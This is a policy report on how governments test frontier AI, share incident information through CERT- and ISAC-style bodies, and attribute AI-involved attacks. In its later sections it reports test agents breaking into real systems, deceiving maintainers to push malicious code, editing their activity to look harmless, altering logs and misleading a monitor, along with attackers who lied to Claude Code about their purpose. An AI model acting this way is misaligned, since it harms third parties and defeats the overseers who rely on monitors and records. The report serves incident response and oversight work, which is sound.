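Many of AISI's technical staff come from AI companies and universities. They need security clearance to read secret intelligence. Clearance can take months, and people who have recently moved to the country may not qualify. An intelligence officer can ask an uncleared tester to check whether a model can do a certain task, but can't explain why the task matters. The tester might then test a slightly different task and correctly report that the model failed, even though it might be able to do the task the officer had in mind.

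Computers cause a similar problem, because if a government scientist sends a secret question about weapons to a model on a company's servers, the secret ends up in the company's logs. Testers can avoid this by running the model on classified government machines, but a frontier model needs a lot of specialised hardware, and the developer has to trust the government with the model's weights. In his June memorandum Trump asked for a plan for high-security computing facilities and a test range for national security. Both depend on funding from Congress. Installing a model on such a system also takes time. If installation took five days in the earlier example, the minister would hear the result three days before release instead of eight.

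In March 2026, as Edwards reported, the American centre began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If this works well enough, the government could test a company's model without seeing the weights or revealing its test questions to the company.

AI developers have another reason to be wary of intelligence agencies. In a test, a model may find an unknown flaw in widely used software. The software's maker would want to fix it, but an agency that spies on foreign computers might prefer to keep it secret and use it. Britain and the United States have formal procedures for deciding whether to disclose such flaws. AI testing could uncover many more flaws, and a company may not want its model to find them for the NSA to exploit.

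Disputes between a government and a developer can also hinder this work. Under the June memorandum, national security agencies are to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's AI policy. The memorandum allows exceptions of up to a year, including for testing and sharing threat intelligence. So the administration evidently expects it might need technical help from a company it has otherwise stopped dealing with.

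The people who could act on a finished joint assessment may not be allowed to read it. Suppose government scientists find that a model gives one correct and very dangerous answer among a hundred wrong ones. If they tell the developer which answer to block, they also reveal which one is correct. They could instead ask the developer to block the whole topic, but this would inconvenience legitimate researchers, who would get no explanation.

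Intelligence agencies have long dealt with this problem. In the Second World War, the Allies often sent aircraft to fly over convoys they had already located by reading coded messages, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found them. The routine security notice to hospitals in the example works in much the same way. Agencies also write reports with a less secret section that readers can pass on. Joint assessments of AI should have such a section from the start, because the developer and the potential victims usually have to prevent the harm.

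### Closeness to the White House

On 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report from the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said CAISSI's leaders should be closer to decision-makers, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

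The informal request to report to a White House office may well be part of the same change. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* revealed the request in November, citing two anonymous former officials, but does not name the office. Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep their newest models from AISI, so he may influence both what the American centre tests and what its British counterpart can see.

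CAISSI has stopped publishing its own assessments of named models, a halt that Congress questioned in August. The halt probably began over the summer, since the centre had assessed GLM-5.2, a model released in June. The centre still helps write guidance, as it did in October, and Scale AI published results from the chemistry test the two developed together.

Some critics fear that the White House is politicising decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials could alter or withhold the centre's findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. Withholding one is easier, because outsiders have no published report to check. The halt in publication is consistent with officials withholding findings, but staff departures or a shift towards classified work could also explain it. The centre appears to have kept publishing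 for some months after Lutnick's invitation, which is weak evidence that the new managers did not simply order it to stop.

A government can distort a technical finding without changing the facts. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraqi weapons found that the government's public dossier had not made clear how limited the evidence was. Butler recommended that the chair of the joint assessments committee be someone "demonstrably beyond influence", probably in their last job. Testers who report informally to a political office are less protected from such influence. They could gain some protection by recording their conclusion, and their doubts about it, before any policy official sees it. A copy could then go to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can read classified material.

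Supporters of the change reply that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The claim about prominence is plausible, since a small body inside a measurement agency, with no permanent director, could easily struggle to get an urgent finding to the president, and a direct line to the White House would help. I find the argument about money weaker, because Congress controls the budget and some of its members are already annoyed that they no longer see the reports.

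Closeness would help testers combine their findings with secret intelligence only if it gave them access to that intelligence. A science and technology office doesn't collect any, so a post at the NSA or on Clayton's staff might be more useful. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if AI companies also hire their own evaluators. A good answer is that government testers could combine their findings with secret reports on attackers, which private evaluators don't usually have access to.

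### How much to keep secret

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objects to the secrecy itself. He told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and that officials should explain such decisions in public. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that few people would oppose defending federal systems against AI, but criticises how little of the process outsiders can check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues against accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

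Some secrecy is necessary. Publishing an informant's report could get the informant killed, and publishing test questions about weapons would help the people the test is meant to stop. But secrecy also hides mistakes. AISI published the router error and the missing defences in Zero Energy, so any reader can allow for them. If a classified test had a similar fault, only a few people with clearance could notice it.

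An institute could reasonably keep sources, targets and dangerous answers secret while publishing the type of test, the main result, its known faults and the testers' confidence. If a result is too sensitive to publish before a release, the institute could set a date for publishing it afterwards. AISI comes fairly close to this on cyber, though it says it can't publish the full scope of its methods. It left its chemistry and biology work out of its research agenda.

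Britain's openness also depends partly on politicians. Downing Street published the AISI directors' letter a day after they sent it, but Burnham agreed with it and used it to support his plans. A letter that embarrassed him would be a better test of AISI's independence.

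## Cyber emergency teams and information-sharing centres as models

Most of the people who would have to patch the servers work for companies, hospitals and local councils and have no security clearance, so they can't see a secret assessment that a minister can read. Cybersecurity specialists have spent almost forty years building organisations that can reach them. Proposals for an AI equivalent usually start from two types, the computer emergency response team (CERT) and the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC).

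### The first emergency team

On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program named after the Cornell graduate student who wrote it, began to spread across the early internet. The computing magazine Communications of the ACM reports that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, because the worm had crippled the network. For three days, two computer scientists at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, led an improvised response. They checked and passed on fixes from researchers at several universities, who had each worked out part of what the worm did. Even so, different groups duplicated much of the work and produced conflicting solutions, according to FIRST, the international association of response teams.

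DARPA set up the first CERT at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, twelve days after the Morris worm appeared. DARPA (1988) explained that computers and networks varied so much that no single organisation could have all the necessary expertise. The team would instead build a network of contacts, including technical experts, site managers, officials and investigators, and coordinate their work in an emergency.

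A modern CERT does roughly the same. If a hospital reports that somebody has broken into its network, a duty officer judges how serious this is, analysts compare it with other reports, and the team tells the hospital how to contain the attack. The team then warns other organisations that use the same software. For voluntary reports of AI-related cyber incidents, CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) sets out a similar sequence of triage, analysis, enrichment (adding what analysts know from elsewhere) and sharing.

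FIRST grew to more than 300 member teams. William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA scientists, thought having many teams worked better than creating one big team, because "nobody would trust that team sufficiently."

### Sharing within an industry

An ISAC circulates warnings among organisations in one sector. The idea comes from a directive on critical infrastructure that President Clinton signed in May 1998. According to NSTAC, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, the directive proposed a private centre to gather, analyse, sanitise and distribute information about threats. Sanitising means removing details that would identify the source. If criminals set up a fake login page to trick one bank's customers, the bank can report it to the financial ISAC. The ISAC passes the address to other banks without naming the first, so they can block the page before the criminals reach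 their customers.

The National Council of ISACs now has 28 member organisations. Participating in an ISAC is much easier for large companies than for small ones. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that the volume of information can be overwhelming and organisations with few security staff may struggle to participate. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that many American local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees and have had to take on more of their own defence since federal support for their ISAC changed.

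Members also tend to receive more information than they share. A member that reports an attack bears the legal risk and spends the staff time, while others get most of the benefit, so members are tempted to read reports without sending any. This happened to the US government's automated feed of threat data, which is not an ISAC but also relies on goodwill. In mid-2018, about two years after it opened, only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing data, though many more were receiving it. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The amount of data shared had fallen by 93%, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. An AI version with only a handful of developers would be even more vulnerable to one of them stopping.

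### From private report to public notice

CERTs also help with coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of dealing with a newly found software flaw:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the software, or to a coordinator such as a CERT if the company doesn't respond.
2. The company's engineers reproduce the flaw and work out which products it affects.
3. They write and test a fix, known as a patch.
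4. Until the patch is ready, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet. This is the embargo, and it normally has a limit. The Carnegie Mellon team's standard limit is 45 days, and that of Google's Project Zero, a group of researchers who look for flaws, is 90.
5. The company publishes the patch with a notice telling users what it repairs and how urgent it is.

The time limit gives the company a reason to hurry. The notice also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Users who patch late may therefore be worse off than before.

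AI models now find software flaws faster than people can process the reports. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run jointly by the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon. A White House official told reporters that it would stop companies from duplicating work on the same flaws, and that engineers from industry and government would decide which to fix first (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Participation is voluntary, and the White House declined to name the companies involved. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that Gold Eagle publishes the flaws through a platform at Carnegie Mellon. The old procedure for handling software flaws still works here because the flaws that AI models find are ordinary ones that somebody can usually patch.

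Most people who share information during an embargo use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains to show whom recipients may tell. The sender chooses the label, and recipients have to ask the sender before sharing the information more widely than the label allows.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
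| Amber | The same, plus clients who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, such as other security teams, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

In the hospital example, the response team might mark the hospital's name red and the signs of the attack green. The labels have no legal force and don't replace government secrecy rules. But people without security clearances can use them, so an AI institute could send defensive advice to companies while restricting the underlying test result to a few named people.

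### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, spread to computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then less than a year old, worked with the health service's IT body and the National Crime Agency from the first afternoon.

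That same afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old security researcher in Devon, noticed the program trying to contact a web address that didn't exist. He registered the address, which turned out to stop new infections because the program shut itself down if the address answered. The NCSC published his account on its website the next day and spent the weekend issuing guidance for organisations whose staff would switch on their computers on Monday morning. Hutchins didn't work for the government, but a trusted official body could check his findings and pass them to everyone who needed them. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, also credits channels between technical experts, which could work "outside the constraints of national politics".

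These channels limited the damage but came too late to prevent it. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw 59 days before the attack, and the health service's IT body had sent alerts in March and April. A department that took 50 days to fix known weaknesses, as British departments did until recently, would have patched the flaw nine days before the attack. The National Audit Office later found that the health service had never rehearsed for a national cyberattack and that nobody was immediately sure who should lead the response. Staff who had lost their email used WhatsApp on their own phones. Hutchins' discovery was also lucky, since the attackers could easily have left the web address out.

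### Versions for AI

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The government appears not to have announced a launch by early December 2026. A body calling itself the AI-ISAC announced its launch in October 2025, but it appears to have no connection to the government's plan.

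The ISAC for the information technology industry responded to the plan with an article entitled *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Using existing ISACs makes sense for attacks that criminals carry out with AI, since a bank needs to hear about an attack on banks whatever tools the attackers used. It makes less sense for dangers that only developers can see, because most members of existing ISACs are potential victims rather than AI developers.

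Carnegie Mellon has had an AI Security Incident Response Team since 2023. Its job is to analyse and respond to security incidents involving AI and to study weaknesses in AI systems, according to *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. The same institute created the original CERT, so the team has inherited contacts across the software industry, but as a university team it can't make a developer hand over anything.

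The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposed something closer to an early-warning system. Its *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) adapts the procedure for reporting software flaws to AI abilities that could threaten public safety, such as helping to design a pathogen. "Finders", who might be developers, outside testers or government evaluators, report a dangerous ability to a government coordinator. The coordinator assesses the report and sends it to "defenders" who can act on it, such as a health agency or the companies that make DNA to order. The proposal draws partly on interviews with 66 experts.

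The think tank estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. With 1,000 reports, each employee would have to handle more than one a week, even if all 15 worked only on reports. That seems feasible if most reports are minor, but a single serious one could occupy the entire staff. The think tank preferred this narrow office to an AI-ISAC partly because it feared that a body covering every AI risk would receive too many reports to respond quickly.

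### A capability has no patch

Disclosure works for software because the company can usually remove the flaw without harming the product. An AI developer can't simply remove a model's hacking skill, because much of that skill comes from being good at programming. The developer can add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release, but none of this helps once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that patching alone is not enough even for organisations that only use AI, because a system's behaviour can change during operation.

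So defenders have to make most of the repairs elsewhere. They can use the model to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, or to improve the screening of DNA orders. In the think tank's scenario, a developer reports that its model has become much better at hacking, and officials and companies spend a year patching infrastructure. A hostile state then builds a similar model and achieves almost nothing with it. But if open-weight models stay only four to seven months behind, defenders may have only that long, rather than a year.

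This also changes when an embargo should end. An embargo on a software flaw can end when the patch is ready, but defenders may never finish the repairs that a model's capability makes necessary, and secrecy stops being useful once attackers know about the capability and can get a model that has it. On AISI's figures, an embargo of 90 days from a closed model's release would end about one to four months before an open-weight equivalent arrived, which would leave some time for a public warning to help. But the secret would be hard to keep after release, because anyone with a subscription can test the model.

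Public notices about dangerous AI capabilities also need more care than notices about software flaws. When a flaw has been patched, readers can protect themselves by installing the patch. Most readers could do nothing about a notice that a model can design a particular toxin, and it might give a few the idea of making one. AISI's findings on Zero Energy were easier to publish because organisations could respond by patching or disconnecting vulnerable systems.

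### When the AI system is the source

A CERT usually receives reports from the owner of the system under attack. In a control incident, the AI system is itself the source of the problem, and its developer may have the only means of stopping it. A CERT that serves only victims will therefore miss what the developer knows.

If Hugging Face and OpenAI had reported what they knew in July 2026 to the same emergency team, its analysts might have linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents by 16 July, four days before OpenAI did. That would have been too late to prevent the break-in, but OpenAI could have stopped its tests sooner if the team had persuaded it to.

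Reporting an incident is also harder for the organisation that caused it. A bank that reports a fake login page is reporting someone else's crime, while a developer that reports its own agent breaking into a company may give that company grounds to sue. ISACs rely on their members' goodwill, which is already limited and would probably be weaker among AI developers. This is an argument for making some reports compulsory.

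### Few developers, each with a lot to lose

An ISAC can protect a bank's identity because thousands of banks could have sent the same report. The think tank expected most early reports of dangerous capabilities to come from just five to ten companies. If only two of them have a model that could do what a report describes, a rival can guess the source correctly half the time even with the name removed. The body receiving the report therefore has to promise the company limits on who will read it and what they may do with it, instead of relying on anonymity.

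A small group has some advantages. Five developers form only ten pairs, so their security teams could keep one another's phone numbers. A member that shares nothing is also easier to notice in a group of five than in a group of five hundred. But the companies lack a neutral party that can see all their reports, because, as Chatham House rightly says, private companies control most of the information about what AI systems do and how they fail.

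Competition law makes direct sharing awkward. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that exchanging information about cyber threats would not typically raise antitrust concerns. The think tank says a dangerous capability is more commercially sensitive, since it may also be a selling point, and suggests a limited legal exemption. Acting on the information is probably the bigger risk. If five rivals agree to hold back their models for two months, that could look like a cartel even if their reason is good. They would be safer if each reported separately to a government office and decided for itself whether to delay.

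Liability worries many companies more. In summer 2026 CISA set up a new council, ANCHOR-CI, for discussions between government and the operators of critical infrastructure. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new council's charter omits the liability protections its predecessor had. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share cyber threat data was due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. That task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met on 12 November and discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Even if Congress renews the law, its protections are for data about cyber threats and probably wouldn't cover a report that a model can help make a pathogen.

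The think tank wants to reassure developers by leaving their training methods out of the reports. That would protect valuable secrets but also hide what made OpenAI's prototype different. When a model behaves unusually, a coordinator should be able to ask for at least an outline of its training and mark the answer red.

### What to copy and what to replace

Governments could copy the round-the-clock duty officer and the contact list almost unchanged. These were missing in 1988, and they don't depend on agreeing what counts as a dangerous capability. Governments could also copy the sharing labels and Gold Eagle's practice of removing duplicates and checking reports before anyone acts on them.

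A new body can inherit trust only by using the people who already have it. CISA has dealt with infrastructure operators for years, but it has been absent from public discussion of the Super Intelligence Force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that without the agency, the Force could struggle to work with those operators. In Britain, the NCSC has relationships with victims, and AISI has them with developers. A joint duty desk would be more useful than a third organisation that had to earn the trust of both groups.

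The desk would need its own rules for reports about capabilities. Each report should state when officials expect attackers to have an equivalent model, rather than when a patch will be ready. Officials could then work backwards from that date, sending defensive advice first and publishing the details of the capability later or not at all. Developers should also get something in return for reporting, such as prompt news of similar behaviour in other companies' models, because experience with the threat-data feed suggests that people stop contributing to a system that doesn't reward them.

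Chatham House goes further, proposing that allied countries' AI institutes form joint rapid-response teams, which the existing international network would likely host. The countries would have to agree on funding, secrecy and who is in charge. The network could start with a shared list of duty officers and call each number every month to check that someone answers. If such a list had existed when OpenAI decided to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, the company could have called a duty officer instead of writing to a public inbox.

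## Working out what happened and which model was involved

Triage is the first rapid judgement of how serious an incident is, what kind it is and who should handle it. Attribution usually takes much longer, because it means establishing whether AI was involved in a harm, which model it was, which account or service it ran through and who instructed it.

If a hospital has lost control of its patient records, the officer can judge how serious the incident is without knowing anything about AI, by asking whether the attack is spreading and whether patients are in danger. The kind of incident can be harder to identify, because AI can play several roles. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, lists some of them for NIST. An AI system may be the target of an attack, or it may help an attacker deceive people, for example by making phishing emails more convincing.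 There may also be no attacker, as in a control incident. Depending on the kind of incident, the officer might need help from the supplier of a hijacked chatbot, the NCSC, or a developer whose agent has escaped from a test.

The officer can act before anyone knows who is responsible, since most ways of containing an attack work no matter who launched it. AI agents make containment harder. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed AI incidents at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, and ExecutiveGov reports their concern that disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent, because it can use many connected services. Responders would also have to cancel the passwords and access keys the agent holds.

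### Four questions with separate answers

Suppose the hospital's records show that an intruder sent thousands of commands in ten minutes and adjusted each one to the previous reply. AI was probably involved, because nobody types that fast and older automated tools rarely adapt so well, but the model could have been any of hundreds.

Investigators might then find the model on a server the attacker rented. If it is a popular open-weight model, there is no account to trace. If the attacker used a closed model, the provider may be able to find the account, but it could be stolen or belong to a reseller with hundreds of customers. Even if the police can name the customer, he may not have ordered the attack. He may have given an agent a harmless task, which it pursued by breaking into the hospital.

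Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions pointed to AI tools. He addressed only whether AI was involved, which may be enough for some purposes. A department can reset its passwords without any attribution, but a company needs to know which account to close, and a government that wants to expel a diplomat needs good evidence of who gave the order.

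### What the provider's records contain

A closed model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls. Investigators can learn more from the logs of those computers than from any other single source, because the logs can show each request and reply, the version of the model, the time and the paying account.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had succeeded against a few. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign while it closed accounts and notified organisations. Anthropic could identify the model and the accounts from its own records, which also contained the attackers' instructions, including a false claim to be testing defences for a security company. It estimated from these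 records that AI had done 80–90% of the work.

Anthropic also concluded with high confidence that the attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. That is harder to establish from a provider's records, because a customer can give a false name and connect through another country. Anthropic published little of the technical evidence, and outside security researchers complained that they couldn't check its conclusion. An intelligence agency might have been able to confirm it from other sources, but a government with only the public report had to rely on Anthropic's interpretation of its own logs.

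A provider can also miss incidents when it searches its own logs. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 cyber test runs and disclosed three breaches, but it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic (2026) explains that staff came across those runs in August, while collecting records for METR, and found a fourth breach, from January. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did and wrote. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, which would have taken a human reader more than 75 working years at a minute each. The wider search found no other breach as serious.

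The workshop's participants noted that resellers, cloud companies and other suppliers, rather than the developer, may control the records, and called for contracts with audit rights and a commitment to keep evidence. Without such a contract, a hospital that bought its AI tool through two intermediaries could spend the first day of an incident finding out who holds the records.

### Three days in July

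Investigators had unusually good conditions for working out what happened in AISI's own incident in July 2026. AISI had started the agents, controlled the machines and had the transcripts, so nobody needed to ask whether AI was involved.

The agents' task was to find protected data in a simulated company network. Unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed it only on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI reports that staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes of the alert and ended every run within an hour. Narayan's claim to The Indian Express that AISI stopped the agents quickly is a fair description of the response on 28 July, but it omits the previous three days, when AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as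 they worked.

Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceived people in the process. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

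These figures suggest that Mythos 5 was more prone to such behaviour, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left account details and written instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. Anyone with only the account records could easily have miscounted the agents, because several agents shared an account and one agent invented several people.

AISI also had to check whether the same thing had happened before unnoticed. It has scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing almost four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

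### Why the agent did it

AISI gave its agents a task, but nobody told them to deceive people. In a control incident like this, investigators may find that nobody told the agents to act as they did, but they still have to explain the behaviour if they want to prevent it.

A transcript often includes the model's written reasoning, but this may not reliably explain why the model acted as it did. In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real companies because they believed they were in a simulation, as the models had often written. In September, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it. The company conceded that it should have avoided strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

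Researchers can test a model's stated reason by replaying the transcript. They put the model back at a chosen point, change one piece of evidence, and record what it does over many attempts. Anthropic did this for the AISI incident. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Inserting a warning about harm to real people before the attack began cut Mythos 5's rate to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this to 5%.

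AISI published its own experiments on 23 October. It gave Mythos 5 a summary of the model's work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the model attacked as often as before. This looks inconsistent with the effect of Anthropic's early warning, probably because AISI's summary put the model at a point where it was already committed to the attack. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead.

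AISI cautioned that written reasoning alone can't establish why the model acted as it did, and that a full answer would need more experiments and information about the model's training. Even with every transcript available, AISI took 87 days from the alert to reach this incomplete explanation.

Misleading reasoning can also defeat the software that investigators use to read transcripts. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed another Mythos 5 breach, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Investigators could reduce this problem by running some scans on the agent's actions alone, without its explanations. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps people check their interpretation of an agent's work against the transcript.

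### Traces the victim can see

The hospital won't have the agent's transcript, but it may have network records, the login the intruder used, and some code or text left behind.

Network records are useful only if the hospital kept them, and an internet address may lead to a rented server, another victim's computer or Tor. A login leads to the person the hospital issued it to, but that person may be a nurse whose password somebody stole.

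Chatty comments and references to software that doesn't exist can be signs that a language model wrote the code, since both are common in models' output. But honest programmers use AI too, and a person could have run the attack with AI-written code. An attacker can also remove or fake these signs. The attacker's methods are weak evidence of which model was involved, because different models often use the same ones. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and four separate Mythos 5 runs used the same kind of public relay service to make their attack tools reachable from the internet.

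A developer can also deliberately add a trace, called a watermark. *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines a watermark as a signal usually embedded in a model's output or its way of generating text, whereas a fingerprint comes from the model's own characteristics. In one common kind of watermark, a secret rule divides the vocabulary in half and the model picks words from one half more often.

If a watermarked model picks favoured words 65% of the time instead of 50%, a 200-word text would contain about 130 of them. Fewer than one in ten thousand unmarked texts of that length would contain that many by chance. A 20-word command would contain about 13, but roughly 13% of unmarked commands would contain at least that many. So a watermark could help identify the source of a long fake report but would help little with the short commands that intruders often leave behind.

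Investigators also need the developer's help to detect a watermark. Rewriting the text weakens the watermark, and a user who runs an open-weight model can often turn watermarking off.

### Fingerprints and their error rates

A fingerprint test compares a suspect model with known ones. It works best when investigators have the model's weights, perhaps from a seized server. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compared methods on 48 altered models from six families. Three methods that examine a model's internals identified the parent model every time, which is consistent with a true success rate between 93% and 100%. Two methods that only question the model succeeded 52.1% and 58.3% of the time. These two look for a secret answer that a developer planted beforehand, so they can't identify models without one. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes the lower reliability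 of question-only tests to the randomness of models' outputs.

Investigators who find an attacker's connection to an AI service can usually only send it prompts and read the replies. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that matches models using answers just one token long. For example, when asked repeatedly for a random number, a model will pick some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. The test was tried on 165 models available through OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models. The full version had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning it wrongly matched different models 7.3% of the time and missed true matches equally often. A shorter version, with about a hundred questions, kept the rate below 11%. The method was much worse at naming a model's family, which it got right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

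Testers can choose which error they would rather make. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) scores how closely a suspect's answers agree with those of a base model. Unrelated models also agree to some extent, with an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, and the test declares a match if the suspect's score reaches

τ = μ + zσ.

If unrelated models' scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of z = 2 lets through about 2.3% of them and z = 3 only about 0.1%. But a higher threshold also rejects more altered models that do descend from the base model.

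Error rates can be much higher on models that the researchers didn't use to develop the test. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) examined a fingerprint based on how many tokens a service counts in a prompt. The fingerprint worked perfectly in development. When the researchers fixed the threshold and tried new models, they could apply the test in only half the cases, and it recognised only half the true matches among those, so it would find roughly one true match in four. Investigators who get no usable reading have learned nothing about the model, so they shouldn't report the result as evidence that a suspected model wasn't involved.

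### One match among 165 models

The following example is illustrative. Police seize an attacker's server, which still has access to an AI service that a reseller runs under a made-up name. Investigators think that any of 165 models could be behind it, each with equal probability. They compare the service with one of them, model A, and get a match. If the test has a 7.3% rate for both kinds of error, the probability that the service really runs model A is

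(1/165 × 0.927) / (1/165 × 0.927 + 164/165 × 0.073) ≈ 7%.

The match makes model A about twelve times as likely as before, but model A is still probably the wrong model. If the investigators tested all 165 models, they should expect about 12 false matches.

Now suppose that an invoice on the server shows that the reseller offered only five models, including A. The same match would then give

0.927 / (0.927 + 4 × 0.073) ≈ 76%.

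A second fingerprint test with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the original 7% only to about 50%, so finding the invoice is more useful than running another test.

The calculation assumes that the true model is on the list, and an attacker's privately altered model wouldn't be. It also assumes that the service still runs the model it ran during the attack. Resellers can change models without telling anyone, and *One Token Is Enough* cites audits in which the models on a substantial fraction of commercial services differed from the developer's version. Even the attacker may not have known which model he was using.

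### Reproducing an incident and preserving evidence

Participants in the NIST workshop warned that AI incidents are hard to reproduce, because a system may respond differently under similar conditions. A single transcript can therefore be misleading. In one of Anthropic's breaches, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped. When researchers replayed the transcript, the model continued the attack in most attempts, so it may have stopped by chance the first time.

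Failing to reproduce an incident is also weak evidence that it never happened. If a model does something in 2% of replays, there is an 82% chance that none of ten replays will show it.

Replaying an incident requires the exact model, its instructions, its tools and everything it had read. OpenAI sensibly took the research prototype behind the Hugging Face breach offline, but outside investigators could reproduce its behaviour only if the company kept a copy and gave them access. The workshop's participants called for detailed records of models, data sources, agents, their access rights and outside suppliers. They also wanted monitoring that captures a system's reasoning, because ordinary network monitoring may miss hidden instructions or a change in the model's behaviour. NIST plans to update its guidance on incident response and may revise its guidance on logging, but the recommendations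 don't require companies to keep anything.

People often have good reasons to clean up after an incident, but doing so can destroy evidence. A hospital wants to wipe its infected computers so it can treat patients, and AISI worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what its agent had left there. Investigators need to copy the evidence quickly, before the cleanup. After someone publicly challenged the AISI agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so a copy made the next day might have missed what it originally did.

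Agents can also alter logs, as METR found in the Hugging Face case. A provider could guard against this by sending an outside body a hash of each day's log. Any later change to the log would change the hash, and the provider would have to reveal the contents only if there was an investigation. Hashing can't detect entries that were false from the start.

### What investigators can know in hours, days and weeks

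The table assumes that somebody has already noticed the incident.

| Time since the alarm | Closed model, with the provider's help | Open-weight model on the attacker's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | The model and account, if the provider has a time or access key to search for | Whether the attack is spreading, and a provisional view on whether AI was involved |
| Days | Most of what the agent did, and other likely victims | How the attacker got in, and possibly the model if police seize a server |
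| Weeks or months | Who was behind the account, with varying confidence, or why an agent acted without instruction | Possibly who ordered the attack, from intelligence or an arrest |

AISI and OpenAI each stopped their agents within about a day of the decisive alarm, and Anthropic took ten days to establish the extent of the espionage campaign. Explaining why incidents happened took longer. Anthropic revised its account of why its models had attacked real companies about six weeks after first publishing it, and METR's independent investigation of the four Anthropic breaches is due to last at least eight weeks.

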